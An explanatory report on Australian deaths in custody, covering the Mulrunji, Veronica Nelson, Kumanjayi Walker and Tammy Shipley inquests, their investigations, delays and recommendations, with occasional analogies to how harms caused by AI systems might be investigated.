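Steadman's evidence shows how quickly an account can change. No one interviewed him until 8 December, almost three weeks after the death, when the watchdog was in charge. The lawyer sitting beside him also represented Hurley. Steadman first said that the fall "didn't look like a heavy fall". When the lawyer queried this, Steadman corrected himself and said it was heavy. A heavy fall made an accident more plausible. Hine did not accuse the lawyer of acting improperly, but thought the watchdog should have insisted on separate lawyers. The watchdog replied that cross-examination at the inquest could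 have exposed any coaching. Hine doubted this, because by then witnesses have committed themselves to a version, and police officers are experienced at giving evidence.

Hine blamed the open finding on the police investigation, but also on Bramwell and the liaison officer repeatedly changing their stories and inventing evidence. Even an excellent investigation might not have established what happened in those few seconds, but it would have given the family less reason to suspect that the police had caused the uncertainty.

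A mandatory inquest guarantees a hearing, but the coroner depends on evidence that someone else has already collected. If that person is a colleague of the officer under suspicion, or works for the developer of an AI system that has done harm, an investigator who uses compulsory powers months later may only add detail to a compromised account.

### The Federal Court judgment

The Federal Court of Australia's *Wotton v State of Queensland (No 5)* (2016) concerned race discrimination by police on Palm Island between 19 and 28 November 2004. Lex Wotton, who had gone to jail over the riot, brought a class action on behalf of the islanders. They argued that police would have acted differently in a community that was not mostly Aboriginal. Their complaints covered the death investigation and the police response to the riot, which included an emergency declaration and searches of homes.

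The New Daily (2016) reported that Justice Debbie Mortimer upheld some of the claims and awarded $220,000 to Wotton and his family. She found that the officers in command of the death investigation had not acted "impartially or independently". Unlike the coroners, she could decide that police had broken discrimination law and order compensation. But the case did not resolve how Mulrunji died, and the judgment came 12 years after his death.

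### Who should investigate

The Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission's *Commission submissions* to the first inquest argued that human rights require a comprehensive investigation whenever the state may be responsible for a death. Clements adopted the Commission's 40 proposed comments with minor changes. She wanted the police watchdog to be actively involved in investigating every death in custody from the start.

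The lawyers assisting the reopened inquest thought this would overburden the watchdog, because most deaths in custody are from natural causes. They suggested that it take sole charge only of suspicious deaths, such as those that follow a violent struggle with police. Hine largely agreed, and recommended that the watchdog be the sole or main investigator when a death in police custody appeared unnatural or followed a police operation. He also recommended that the government give it the money and legal powers to do this.

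The watchdog objected that it would be usurping the State Coroner's role, that it lacked the resources and powers, and that the plan was impractical. Its objection about powers was weak, because a 2008 agreement with the police and the State Coroner already recognised that it could take over such investigations. Its objection about resources was stronger, because an independent body without enough investigators would have to keep relying on the police.

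Scott Bray and Scraton (2020), in *Submission to the Select Committee into the High Level of First Nations*, urged the New South Wales parliament to ensure that police do not investigate police. They suggested, among other things, an independent panel that could investigate and bring in community members and experts from several fields to work with the coroner.

The argument resumed in May 2025, when Kumanjayi White, a Warlpiri man, died after two plain-clothes police officers restrained him in an Alice Springs supermarket. According to the law firm Go To Court's summary of the dispute, the Australian Human Rights Commission wants police to stop investigating deaths in custody, because the practice creates mistrust and leaves the coroner relying on police evidence. The usual example of an alternative is Northern Ireland's Police Ombudsman, an office outside the police that investigates officers'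 conduct with its own staff. The president of the Northern Territory Police Association replied that the territory's police were best placed to investigate, and the Chief Minister, Lia Finocchiaro, also supported keeping the investigation internal.

The practical argument for using police investigators is that police forces already employ detectives and forensic specialists, and in remote places police may be the only people who can secure a scene within minutes. On Palm Island, though, the officers closest to the scene were those who most needed investigating, and even the Townsville team took more than three hours to arrive. An independent body based in a distant city would probably take longer, and until it arrived someone would still have to guard the scene and keep the witnesses apart.

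## Veronica Nelson and a private contractor's records

Police held most of the early evidence about Mulrunji's death. When Veronica Nelson died in a Melbourne women's prison on 2 January 2020, a private company, Correct Care Australasia, held much of the early evidence about her death. The Victorian government paid the company to provide health care at the prison, and the company's staff had assessed Nelson, treated her and written her medical notes.

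Veronica, as her family and the coroner call her, was a 37-year-old Gunditjmara, Dja Dja Wurrung, Wiradjuri and Yorta Yorta woman. The coroner, Simon McGregor, heard from 59 witnesses over five weeks in April and May 2022, according to the Victorian Aboriginal Legal Service (2024), which represented Veronica's partner, Percy Lovett. McGregor concluded that her death was preventable. He published his findings on 30 January 2023, and the court replaced them with an amended version that August (Coroners Court of Victoria, *Finding into the passing of Veronica Nelson*, 2023).

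### From the arrest to the cell

Police arrested Veronica in central Melbourne on 30 December 2019 for breaching bail and on suspicion of shoplifting. They handcuffed her, which McGregor later found unjustified.

The next day she represented herself and asked a magistrate for bail. Normally the prosecution has to show why someone should stay in custody before trial. But Victoria had tightened its bail laws in 2018, after a man on bail drove into pedestrians in central Melbourne and killed six people. For many charges the accused now had to justify their own release, which is known as a reverse onus. A person accused of a further offence while on bail could face the strictest version and have to prove "exceptional circumstances", as someone charged with murder would. Repeated shoplifting was enough for this test to apply. The magistrate refused bail, and Veronica went to the Dame Phyllis Frost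 Centre, a maximum-security prison.

A Correct Care doctor, Sean Runacres, assessed her when she arrived. She was very thin, withdrawing from opioids and vomiting. AAP's *Indigenous woman's death in custody to go unpunished* reported that she asked for help 49 times over the next 36 hours, and that prison officers and health staff turned her away. She made the requests over her cell intercom. In the Victorian Aboriginal Legal Service's *Veronica Nelson Family Statement* (2023), her mother, Donna Nelson, describes Veronica calling out for her dead father and an officer telling her to stop screaming because she was disturbing the other prisoners. She weighed 33 kilograms when staff found her dead in her cell on the morning of 2 January.

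### The medical cause and whether she could have lived

The autopsy showed that Veronica had Wilkie syndrome, a rare condition in which an artery squeezes the upper part of the small intestine and stops food from passing through. People who have it vomit and lose weight. The weight loss can make the blockage worse by shrinking the pad of fat that normally keeps the artery clear of the intestine.

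Opioid withdrawal also causes vomiting, as well as diarrhoea. Either condition can deplete the body's water and electrolytes, the dissolved salts that keep the heart beating regularly. Veronica had both conditions, so it was hard to say how much each had contributed. The experts' evidence left McGregor with three possibilities: Wilkie syndrome was mainly responsible for her symptoms and malnutrition, withdrawal was mainly responsible, or the two were equally responsible. He included both conditions and malnutrition in the medical cause of death.

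The medical experts agreed that Nelson had needed hospital treatment, so McGregor could decide whether she could have been saved without settling the main cause. Croakey's *Why the health sector must engage with the coronial findings* quotes him calling the dispute about that cause "immaterial to this point". A hospital would have given her intravenous fluids and replaced the missing electrolytes, which would have corrected her condition whichever illness had caused it.

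This reasoning also weakens the defence that a prison doctor or nurse could hardly be blamed for failing to diagnose a condition that many doctors never see. They only had to recognise that a severely underweight woman who kept vomiting was too ill to stay in a cell.

The same approach could help with AI harms whose cause remains uncertain. If an online pharmacy's chatbot gives a fatal answer, investigators might show that a simple dose check would have blocked it, regardless of whether the fault lay in the chatbot's training or the pharmacy's instructions. The approach is less useful when the possible causes need different remedies. If Veronica had needed one treatment for withdrawal and a conflicting one for Wilkie syndrome, McGregor could not have set the experts' disagreement aside so easily.

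### The evidence from Correct Care and the department

Corrections Victoria, the state's prison service, ran the prison, employed the officers and controlled the intercom. Correct Care provided only health care, under a contract managed by Justice Health, a unit of the justice department. All three had an interest in how the death was explained.

Donna Nelson says the prison, the department and Justice Health each argued that her daughter Veronica's death did not need an inquest. This argument could have succeeded under Victoria's exception for natural causes, since Wilkie syndrome is a natural disease. A less sceptical coroner who read the autopsy report alongside a reassuring account of Veronica's care might have concluded that there was nothing to examine in public.

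After Veronica Nelson died, two supposedly independent medical reviews assessed her care. McGregor called them "grossly inadequate and misleading", according to Robinson Gill Lawyers, which represented Donna Nelson. Staff also held a debrief at which, Donna Nelson said, they "patted each other on the back for a job well done".

According to Robinson Gill, the inquest also heard that a critical witness had been discouraged from coming forward and that medical records had been fabricated. The firm says the evidence from Correct Care and the department revealed "a series of self-serving cover-ups". Robinson Gill acted for one side, and an inaccurate note does not prove an organised cover-up. But McGregor's own harsh description of the reviews shows that he could not rely on these organisations to assess themselves.

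McGregor could check their accounts against the intercom recordings, which captured the words and times of Veronica's requests and the officers' replies. No one could reasonably claim that she had stayed quiet or rarely asked for anything. The recordings were much less useful for examining the medical assessment on her arrival, which took place face to face. He had to compare the written notes of that assessment with the testimony of the people in the room and with the condition of her body two days later.

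He found the assessment inadequate. Runacres appealed against some of the findings about him, and Justice Quigley dismissed the appeal on 11 June 2024, almost four and a half years after the death, according to the Supreme Court of Victoria's *Summary of Judgment, Runacres v The Coroners Court of Victoria* (2024).

### The referral to prosecutors

Lovett (2022), in *Submissions of Uncle Percy Lovett*, asked McGregor to refer Correct Care to prosecutors, along with the individual doctors, nurses and prison officers responsible for neglecting Veronica. He also wanted the findings to strongly condemn what had happened, arguing that this would help with accountability and prevention.

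Torre (2023), in *Victorian coroner refers prison contractor to prosecutors over death in custody*, reported that McGregor had concluded Correct Care might have broken workplace safety law, which in Victoria protects people affected by a business as well as its employees. McGregor therefore had to refer the company to prosecutors, as Victorian coroners must when they believe a serious offence may have been committed in connection with a death. This threshold is much lower than the one in New South Wales, so the referral did not mean he expected a court to find the company guilty.

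WorkSafe Victoria, the workplace safety regulator, began investigating Correct Care and the department in May 2022, while the inquest was sitting. In August 2024 it announced that there was insufficient evidence to prosecute either. It had considered material from the inquest and would take no further action "at this time". As of that announcement, no one had been charged over the death.

WorkSafe reportedly believed that individuals had made errors but that there was too little evidence of poor company procedures, according to the National Indigenous Times' *No charges to be laid over the "harrowing" death of Veronica Nelson*. The distinction matters in safety law because the case against a company usually depends on how it organised the work. But staff can routinely depart from sound written procedures. McGregor had noted many examples of people responsible for Veronica's care following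 internal and sometimes informal practices without considering whether they were justified. An informal practice shared by enough employees is arguably part of how the company operates, but this is hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt when most of the documents are the company's own.

The same problem would arise if an AI developer had a careful written testing policy but often skipped the tests before deadlines. An investigator would need to see internal messages and test results as well as the policy.

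### Changes to bail and prison health care

McGregor criticised the bail laws as well as the prison. He found that the laws discriminated against First Nations people and were incompatible with Victoria's human rights charter, and he called them a "complete and unmitigated disaster", according to the Federation of Community Legal Centres (2023). He recommended urgent changes. He could examine the bail laws because they were part of how Veronica came to be in the cell, even though they had nothing to do with her medical treatment.

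Within days, the Magistrates' Court of Victoria accepted the recommendations directed to it (*Veronica Nelson coronial recommendations*, 2023). Corrections Victoria also responded quickly, with a statement that acknowledged the recommendations and conceded that "we must do better". Public bodies must reply to recommendations in writing within three months, and the Coroners Court of Victoria publishes their replies.

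Changing the bail laws required an Act of parliament. The Bail Amendment Act 2023, which took effect in March 2024, narrowed the reverse onus so that people accused of repeated minor offences would be less likely to face it. It also abolished the separate offences of breaching bail conditions and of committing another serious offence while on bail. Veronica's family had campaigned to remove the reverse onus altogether, in a reform they called Poccum's Law after her family nickname.

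Much of the reform did not last. In March 2025, amid public concern about repeat offending, parliament passed a new bail law that brought back both offences and made it harder to get bail on some serious charges. A second law later that year introduced a tougher test for some people accused of offending while already on bail. The politics had changed without any change in the evidence from the inquest. A coroner can show how a law contributed to one death, but a government also has to answer for crimes committed by people on bail. The Coroners Act does not oblige a government to keep a reform it has adopted.

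The change to prison health care has been more durable, though limited. On the day of the findings, Torre reported that public health services would take over from Correct Care in Victoria's women's prisons in July 2023. The government had made this decision before it received McGregor's recommendations, but after the hearings had made the case notorious. It did not abandon private prison health care, since another private company, GEO, replaced Correct Care in the state's publicly run men's prisons. A change of provider also does not by itself make the records more reliable.

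### When the service provider keeps the records

Medical notes are supposed to help the next nurse or doctor treat the patient, but after a death they also become evidence about the people who wrote them and the company that employed them. The company may therefore have a reason to make its records look better, or to accept a flattering version without checking. Even an honest company will tend to record what it thinks is important, which may leave out the patient's own account.

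The government department that had hired Correct Care was poorly placed to correct this. It was responsible for the prison and for choosing and supervising the contractor, so serious criticism of the company would also reflect on the department. A hospital or bank that has bought an AI system could have a similar conflict of interest if the system harms someone. The buyer and the developer might blame each other, which would at least bring out some evidence, but they might also agree that the harm was unavoidable.

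The intercom recordings were valuable partly because Correct Care did not control them. The closest equivalent for an AI system would be a copy of its inputs and outputs held by someone other than the developer, such as the deployer or the user. That copy would show what the system did even if the developer's logs were missing or incomplete. To find out why, investigators would still need the developer's test results and internal warnings, as McGregor needed the medical notes and evidence from the people who wrote them.

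## Kumanjayi Walker and compelled testimony

Christopher Hurley had to testify at the inquest into Mulrunji's death. In 2022, the Northern Territory constable who had shot Kumanjayi Walker, a young Aboriginal man, argued that a coroner could not make him answer questions if his answers might lead to his dismissal. The courts took eight months to decide the question.

Kumanjayi Walker was a 19-year-old Warlpiri and Luritja man. Warlpiri people use the name Kumanjayi for someone who has died, and the coroner, Elisabeth Armitage, called him Kumanjayi throughout the inquest.

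### The shooting and the years that followed

Yuendumu is a mostly Aboriginal community about 300 kilometres north-west of Alice Springs. On 6 November 2019 Kumanjayi, who had breached a suspended sentence, ran towards two local officers with a small axe to avoid arrest. Sergeant Julie Frost, who ran the police station, then planned to arrest him at 5 a.m. on 10 November, when he would probably be asleep. Her plan included a local officer who knew his family. The Immediate Response Team, a part-time unit for high-risk jobs, came from Alice Springs to help.

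One of its members was Constable Zachary Rolfe. Armitage (2025), in *Inquest into the death of Kumanjayi Walker*, found that he deliberately ignored the plan and led the team straight to the houses where Kumanjayi might be. On the evening of 9 November, Rolfe and another officer found Kumanjayi in a small, dark living room. When Rolfe told him to put his hands behind his back, Kumanjayi stabbed him near the collarbone with a small pair of scissors, causing a minor wound. Rolfe shot Kumanjayi once in the back, then twice more in the side while the other officer was on top of him, holding him down. Kumanjayi died at the police station just over an hour later. The nurses had left Yuendumu that morning after break-ins at their homes, so the community had no working clinic.

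| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2019 | Rolfe faces a charge of murder |
| 10 March 2022 | A jury acquits him after a five-week trial |
| 5 September 2022 | The inquest opens |
| 25 October 2022 | Armitage rules that police witnesses must answer questions even if they risk disciplinary action |
| 23 November 2022 | The inquest pauses for a Supreme Court challenge |
| 12 December 2022 | The Supreme Court rejects the challenge |
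| June 2023 | The Court of Appeal rejects Rolfe's appeal |
| February 2024 | Rolfe returns to give evidence |
| November 2024 | Lawyers make their closing arguments |
| 7 July 2025 | Armitage delivers her findings at Yuendumu |

### The right to stay silent

The dispute began with Sergeant Paul Kirkby, who had regularly supervised Rolfe's shifts. Counsel assisting asked him about misuse of body-worn cameras, attempts to falsify evidence on them, and whether he and other officers were racist. Kirkby's lawyer objected that the answers could lead to police disciplinary action. Lawyers for Rolfe and another sergeant, Lee Bauwens, supported the objection. Rolfe cited the same ground when he refused to answer questions at his first appearance in November.

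The officers were relying on penalty privilege, which can allow someone to withhold an answer that might lead to a civil or disciplinary penalty, such as dismissal. The better-known privilege against self-incrimination protects people from having to help prove a criminal charge against themselves. A constable who admits in one answer to switching off his camera and then hitting a prisoner, for example, could face both an assault charge for the blow and dismissal for breaking the rules on cameras. Rolfe's acquittal had removed most of his criminal risk over the shooting, but he was still a police employee when the inquest began.

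Section 38 of the Northern Territory's Coroners Act lets a coroner compel an answer that would "criminate" a witness, in return for a self-incrimination certificate. The officers argued that the section covered only crimes and left penalty privilege intact. If they were right, a coroner could force the constable to admit the assault but not to admit switching off the camera.

Armitage (2022) rejected the argument in *Inquest into the death of Kumanjayi Walker (Ruling No 5)*. She thought penalty privilege probably did not apply at inquests, because courts had developed it for cases where one side seeks a penalty against the other, and coroners impose no penalties. She did not have to decide this, because she held that section 38 would override the privilege anyway. Parliament had added the section in 2002 because witnesses were refusing to answer coroners' questions. The then Attorney-General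 had explained that some witnesses, such as doctors, might fear civil or disciplinary proceedings more than prosecution. The certificate also applies in civil cases, which would make little sense if the section dealt only with criminal risk.

The officers relied mainly on a South Australian case, but that state's Act gave witnesses an unqualified right not to incriminate themselves, so the odd result in the Northern Territory could not arise there. Their practical worry was more reasonable than their legal argument. Armitage acknowledged that a certificate might not stop investigators from using an answer to find other evidence, and that some disciplinary bodies might still use the answer itself. Kirkby accepted a certificate and continued giving evidence.

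Rolfe and Bauwens took the issue to the Supreme Court, which heard the case over two days in November 2022. The judgment, *Bauwens & Anor v The Territory Coroner* (Kelly, 2022), went further than Armitage had needed to. The QLDR's *NT cop loses inquest fight to stay silent* quotes Justice Judith Kelly's conclusion that penalty privilege "is not available in a coronial inquest under the Act". On appeal, the territory's Attorney-General proposed a compromise in which the privilege would apply but a certificate could protect the witness, according to Barry Nilsson's *Self-incrimination privilege in Coronial Inquests, not an automatic right to silence*. The Court of Appeal ruled against Rolfe, citing the 2002 amendment, according to AAP's *Rolfe loses bid to block inquest questioning*. By then Rolfe had left the police, so disciplinary action was presumably much less of a threat to him.

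He eventually gave evidence over many days and had to answer questions about his attitudes and his colleagues as well as the arrest. For two years he had objected to evidence about racism. But in February 2024 he testified that racist language was normal at the Alice Springs police station, and that the Tactical Response Group, a specialist police unit, had an annual award with a racist name. Neither Armitage nor counsel assisting had known he would raise this.

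Senior officers at first denied that the awards were racist, but copies and photographs proved that they were. Michael Murphy, a former police commissioner, admitted that he had learned of the awards in August 2023 and had failed to order an investigation. The documents made Rolfe's testimony much stronger, since his word alone would have been weak evidence when he had an interest in showing that his own language was ordinary.

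### What the phone added to the video

Body-worn cameras recorded the entire shooting, including the time of each shot to the second, so Armitage had a kind of evidence that the coroners on Palm Island had lacked. But the footage could not show why Rolfe had ignored a written plan, so she turned partly to messages on his phone.

The inquiry had begun to widen before anyone analysed the messages. In a draft report of January 2021, Detective Superintendent Scott Pollock, the first head of the coronial investigation, questioned Rolfe's honesty in his application to join the police, his use of force and his superiors' supervision of him. Another detective had reviewed 46 occasions on which Rolfe used force and considered it unjustified in five. Pollock received the contents of the phone only a week or two before he left the role. His successor sent them to the police professional standards unit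 instead of analysing them himself.

The messages made racism an issue in the inquiry and gave Armitage much more evidence about supervision. Rolfe and his colleagues had used racist terms for the people they policed, and at least one sergeant who reviewed Rolfe's use of force had joined in. Rolfe also expressed contempt for "bush cops", the officers stationed in remote communities, and boasted that the Immediate Response Team let him do "cowboy stuff with no rules". Claudia Campagnaro, a former constable and Rolfe's former partner, testified that racist language was so common at the station that she became desensitised to it. She had not complained, because her superiors used it too. A constable whose sergeants shared his attitudes could reasonably expect them to overlook complaints about him.

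A request for the police force's records might have missed these conversations, because they were on an officer's phone. An inquiry into an AI developer could have the same problem if staff discussed a safety failure on their personal phones.

### Whether the inquest went too far

Rolfe's lawyers argued that the inquest's examination of him should cover only 6 to 9 November 2019, the days he was involved with Kumanjayi. They asked Armitage to exclude eight kinds of evidence, including Rolfe's job application, disciplinary record, earlier uses of force and possible drug use. In their view, the inquest had become "a Royal Commission into Zachary Rolfe". Bauwens's lawyers also warned Armitage against a roving inquiry.

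Armitage accepted that a coroner cannot follow every remote cause. But the Northern Territory's Act requires a coroner investigating a death in custody to examine the person's care, supervision and treatment, and to make relevant recommendations for preventing similar deaths. She also relied on a Queensland judge's earlier ruling in the Palm Island litigation that a matter could be connected with a death without directly causing it. The police force agreed that she could properly explore whether Rolfe's racism was connected with the death.

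Armitage had a strong case for examining Rolfe's attitude to other police. He discarded the plan of Frost, a female "bush cop", and Armitage found that he thought he knew better than Frost did. Without evidence of that attitude, it would have been hard to explain why he discarded the plan, which was the most important decision of the evening.

The link with racism was less certain. Armitage found that Rolfe's racist attitudes may have affected how dangerous he thought Kumanjayi was, and may have contributed to his failure to reduce the risk of a fatal confrontation. She did not find that racism had motivated him to shoot. News reports that Rolfe was racist can easily make her finding sound stronger than it was.

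The coroner's recommendation furthest from the shooting was that health services screen children under five for developmental problems. She reasoned that childhood trauma and a probable brain injury had left Kumanjayi with poor impulse control, and that early treatment might prevent other deadly conflicts with police. This is defensible as prevention, but it shows why Rolfe's lawyers worried about how broad the inquest would become. She set some limits, declining to make recommendations about housing or jury selection. She also did not grant the family's request for a separate commission of inquiry into police racism.

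### Findings after the acquittal

Armitage could not suggest that Rolfe had committed a crime or say anything that undermined the jury's verdict. The criminal charges concerned only the second and third shots, so she could examine the first more freely. She found that Kumanjayi's attack with the scissors was sudden and dangerous, but rejected Rolfe's claim that Kumanjayi had put a hand on his gun before he fired.

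Her main conclusion was that the death was avoidable. She called it a case of "officer induced jeopardy", in which police needlessly put themselves in danger and then have to use deadly force to protect themselves. This let her criticise how the arrest began without deciding whether the fatal shots were lawful.

Armitage also found that the police force had "significant hallmarks of institutional racism". Its senior managers had failed to act on several complaints that Rolfe had used excessive force, and on a Local Court judge's finding that he had assaulted an Aboriginal man and lied about it in court. She criticised the health department for withdrawing the clinic staff without a written risk assessment or proper consultation with local Warlpiri staff, but did not blame individuals for a difficult decision.

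Her numbered list contains 33 recommendations, although SBS and other outlets reported 32. She wanted police to:

- agree with the people of Yuendumu when officers should go unarmed in the community;
- restrict the open carrying of semi-automatic rifles;
- publish an anti-racism strategy and regular figures on Aboriginal recruitment;
- separate police witnesses after a death in custody until they have given statements.

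The health department should withdraw staff from a community only as a last resort, after consulting residents and Aboriginal staff.

Police made some changes during the inquest. They abolished the Immediate Response Team and required a senior sergeant to audit every use of force after a supervisor had assessed it. In 2022 they told the inquest that they expected to begin testing officers for drugs and alcohol that December. Testing required a change in the law, and Armitage knew of no progress on it when she wrote her findings. She recommended mandatory testing after critical incidents.

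On the day of the findings, the Northern Territory Police Force acknowledged them and said the inquest had examined "broader systemic and cultural challenges". The Northern Territory Anti-Discrimination Commission's *Kumanjayi Walker Inquest* (2025) went further and described racism as entrenched in the force. Brennan (2025) reported in *Kumanjayi Walker's family say police accountability urgently needed* that Kumanjayi's family were disappointed that none of the recommendations would hold police accountable. Munn and Hurley (2025) argued in *Kumanjayi Walker's inquest must signal a turning point* that police should stop investigating police.

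### Why the public account took almost six years

The criminal case accounts for much of the delay. The jury reached its verdict 28 months after the shooting, and the inquest opened six months later. But the inquest took almost three years, longer than the prosecution.

Armitage wrote that the main reason for the delay was the time needed to deal with applications from Rolfe and Bauwens, though she did not criticise them for using their legal rights. The inquest heard no witnesses between March 2023 and February 2024. The death of Kumanjayi White, Walker's cousin, delayed the findings again in 2025, according to Green Left's *Coroner finds Zachary Rolfe, who killed Kumanjayi Walker, racist* (2025).

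Burstyner and Grant (2025), in *Australian Coronial Litigation*, studied court judgments from 1993 to 2022 and found that cases against coroners had become more common across the country, while applicants' success rates had fallen. Even an unsuccessful challenge can delay an inquest for months.

During the prosecution, separate police teams had investigated the death for the criminal court and the coroner. This arrangement left one assistant commissioner unsure whether she was giving a statement voluntarily or under compulsion, which could have determined whether a criminal court would admit it. In November 2020 another assistant commissioner suspended the coronial team's examination of the criminal case, fearing that the team's criticism would damage the prosecution. He withdrew the order three days later, after receiving legal advice that he had no authority to issue it.

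Armitage concluded that the criminal investigation should have priority and that coronial investigators could gather any further evidence afterwards. Since November 2022, police policy has put one senior officer in charge of both investigations. This should reduce the confusion, but it may delay questions about recruitment or supervision that prosecutors do not need to ask. Pollock's separate team had raised those questions in writing by January 2021, 14 months before the verdict.

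## Tammy Shipley, delay and the fate of recommendations

Tammy Shipley, a 47-year-old Aboriginal mother of five, died at Silverwater Women's Correctional Centre in Sydney on 20 December 2022 after drinking at least 20 litres of water. The New South Wales State Coroner, Teresa O'Sullivan, delivered her findings on 19 November 2026, three years and eleven months after the death. In the meantime, another coroner had reported on a prisoner who died in the same way. In April 2026, the prison service was still working on the policy it had promised in response to that report.

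### Eleven days on remand

According to The Queenslander's *Systemic failures before Aboriginal woman died in jail* (2026), O'Sullivan found that Tammy died because the water had lowered the sodium in her blood (hyponatraemia). She also named complications of schizoaffective disorder, an illness that combines psychosis with severe mood changes.

Police had taken Tammy into custody 11 days earlier on shoplifting charges. She did not tell them about her illness and they did not check, although two weeks before she had told officers at a police station that she could hear her neighbour talking in her head. O'Sullivan thought police had missed a chance to recognise her illness and perhaps keep her out of the criminal justice system. The court's records then did not show that she had no bail on some other charges. The judge made orders he thought would lead to her release, but she stayed in prison.

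No psychiatrist or mental health nurse saw her during those 11 days. She had twice tried to harm herself in custody, so officers were supposed to monitor her constantly, in person and on camera. O'Sullivan found that they had not, and that checks at the required intervals would probably have prevented her from drinking so much water. Counsel assisting, Peggy Dwyer, told the inquest that camera footage and prison records showed Tammy repeatedly getting water that morning, according to SBS's *Family express grief at inquest into Tammy Shipley's death at Silverwater Correctional*.

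She began vomiting after 10 a.m., had seizures shortly before noon and was lying face down on the floor about an hour later. Earlier in the day an officer had smelt faeces in the cell and hurriedly closed the door. Staff began resuscitation 23 minutes after someone first saw her on the floor.

The cameras recorded the danger as it developed, but nobody acted on it. Records help investigators afterwards, but they protect people only if someone is watching or an alarm goes off in time. An AI company that stores every conversation but reviews none until someone dies has the same weakness.

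O'Sullivan made ten recommendations to the police, to Corrective Services NSW, which runs the prisons, and to Justice Health, which provides their medical care. She wanted regular monitoring of prison footage, better keeping and cross-checking of mental health records, and a review of the unit where Tammy had been living, which was meant to be therapeutic but was "austere and depressing". She acknowledged that the prison had already made some changes. Under the government's memorandum, ministers have until about May 2027 to report on what they are doing in response.

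A dispute over what the inquest could cover caused part of the long wait. The police commissioner argued that officers' dealings with Tammy before she went to prison were outside the coroner's jurisdiction. The Supreme Court disagreed and allowed O'Sullivan to examine the wider circumstances that had led to Tammy's continued detention. If the police had won, the inquest might have focused on the cell and explained very little about why a seriously ill woman was in it. O'Sullivan had already issued a decision in the case on 16 January 2025, according to the online database entry *Inquest into the death of Tammy Michelle Shipley* (Coronial, 2025), but the findings took another 22 months.

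The court challenge probably explains only some of the delay. Gregory Merriman, a 58-year-old Yuin man, died of a heart attack at another Silverwater prison a week after Tammy died. Officers had used pepper spray metres from his cell before his death. Giorgianni (2026) reported in *NSW Coroners Court hands down findings in Aboriginal death in custody* that his family received the findings in March 2026, still more than three years after he died.

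### Why findings take years

A committee of the New South Wales parliament spent almost a year examining the state's coronial system and made 35 recommendations for overhauling it in April 2022. In NSW Parliament's media release *Coronial jurisdiction in NSW*, the committee's chair described a "significant and growing backlog of cases" and pointed to staff shortages and an outdated court structure. Hugh Dillon, a former deputy state coroner, wrote in *Is reform on the way (at last) for the NSW coronial system?* that the inquiry had exposed a system that was "badly designed, under-resourced and performing poorly".

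The backlog of mandatory inquests is probably still growing. In the NSW State Coroner's *Deaths in Custody/Police Operations Report* for 2025, O'Sullivan counted 66 new deaths in custody or police operations and 44 completed inquests into such deaths, both records. The year before, coroners received 48 new cases and completed 33. Over the two years, new cases exceeded completed ones by 37. The backlog may have grown by slightly less than that, because coroners sometimes decide later that a death did not happen in custody or a police operation.

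The case numbers in O'Sullivan's report begin with a year, which gives a rough idea of how long each case had been waiting.

| Year in case number | Inquests completed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 |
| 2019 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 |
| 2021 | 7 |
| 2022 | 11 |
| 2023 | 11 |
| 2024 | 8 |

Of these 44 cases, 25 dated from 2022 or earlier, and the typical case had been open for about three years. These figures could understate the delays, since the table omits unfinished cases. But eight inquests finished by the end of the year after the case opened, so a long wait is not inevitable.

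O'Sullivan attributed the age of the cases to a general rise in deaths reported to coroners, the time investigations take, and the pandemic. Coroners may also have to wait for police or Corrective Services to finish their own internal investigations, which can raise new questions for the inquest. In May 2025 she gave both agencies 16 weeks instead of 12 to send her their reports, to improve the evidence. Pathologists now also have 16 weeks for the final post-mortem report. An extra month makes little difference to a case that lasts three years. If agencies keep to these deadlines, most of the wait must come after the first reports arrive, while the coroner gathers more evidence and looks for a hearing date.

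New South Wales could shorten the queue by holding fewer inquests. Its coroners completed 32 inquests into deaths in custody in 2025, and 17 of them concerned natural deaths. An exception like Victoria's would let a coroner skip many of these, but the same exception could have covered Veronica Nelson's death.

Delay also makes inquests less useful. The Australian Lawyers Alliance's *NSW Coroner’s Court needs restructure and more resourcing to reduce delays* describes a five-year inquest into a teenager's death. Catherine Henry, a spokesperson for the Alliance, said such waits can reduce the quality of the evidence and the value of any recommendations.

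The second problem arose in the case of Moses Kellie, who died in immigration detention in Sydney. His case number dates from 2019 and the inquest ended in 2025. The coroner recommended better mental health training for staff of Serco, the private company that had been running the detention centre. Serco replied that it supported the idea and had prepared new training, but had lost the contract before fully introducing it. The coroner had foreseen this and addressed the recommendations to Serco or whichever company replaced it. Recommendations from an inquiry into an AI system would need similar wording, because a hospital or bank could easily change its supplier within six years and the developer would almost certainly have replaced the model.

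### What happens to recommendations

An agency that replies to a recommendation may not agree with it or act on it, and any change it does make may not prevent a death. Twenty of the 44 inquests completed in 2025 led to recommendations. O'Sullivan's report sets out the replies that had arrived by the following April, and marks a missing reply as "awaiting" if the agency still has time and "overdue" if it has missed the six-month deadline.

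The inquest into the death of Daniel Turnbull is the most relevant to understanding Tammy Shipley's. Turnbull, who had schizophrenia, died of hyponatraemia after drinking too much water in a prison cell under 24-hour surveillance. His case number dates from 2022, the year Tammy died, and the findings came in 2025. The coroner, Erin Kennedy, recommended teaching officers that drinking a lot of water quickly can be fatal, and that they should step in before a prisoner shows symptoms. She also asked Corrective Services to consider specifying who watches the camera in an observation cell, how often, and what they should look for.

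Corrective Services replied that it was developing a policy on when staff may restrict a prisoner's water. The policy is relevant, but it does not address the recommendation about training, because an officer who does not know that drinking too much water can kill may never think of restricting it. Justice Health said it had nearly finished a new version of the form used to inform officers of a prisoner's health problems, with prompts about excessive thirst. The two agencies also agreed to support a joint document on monitoring. These plans are sensible, but the agencies had still not completed them more than three years after both deaths.

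An inquest that ended in 2025 could not have saved Tammy. When a danger is this easy to explain, a warning to every prison within weeks of the first death would probably do more good than a thorough recommendation three years later. Early warnings would matter even more for a faulty chatbot, which can give the same dangerous answer to thousands of people during an inquiry.

Replies to the other inquests vary a good deal. The following examples show how far some of the recommendations had got by April 2026.

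| Inquest | Recommendation | Reply | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonso Ceniccola | Consider a formal induction for officers in a unit for high-risk prisoners | Corrective Services created one | Induction checklist completed |
| Michael Sanderson | Ask prisoners with advanced cancer whether staff may keep relatives informed | Justice Health agreed | Policy review under way |
| Emmett Brown | Separate officers after a death until they have written their reports | Corrective Services said this may not always be possible | None |
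| Alan Green | Consider more training on how to report a fleeing car's speed by radio | Police disagreed, saying that existing rules and training covered it | None |
| Muhammad Hafizuddin bin Zaini | Check all living areas of a detention centre for self-harm hazards | The federal government had not yet replied | None |

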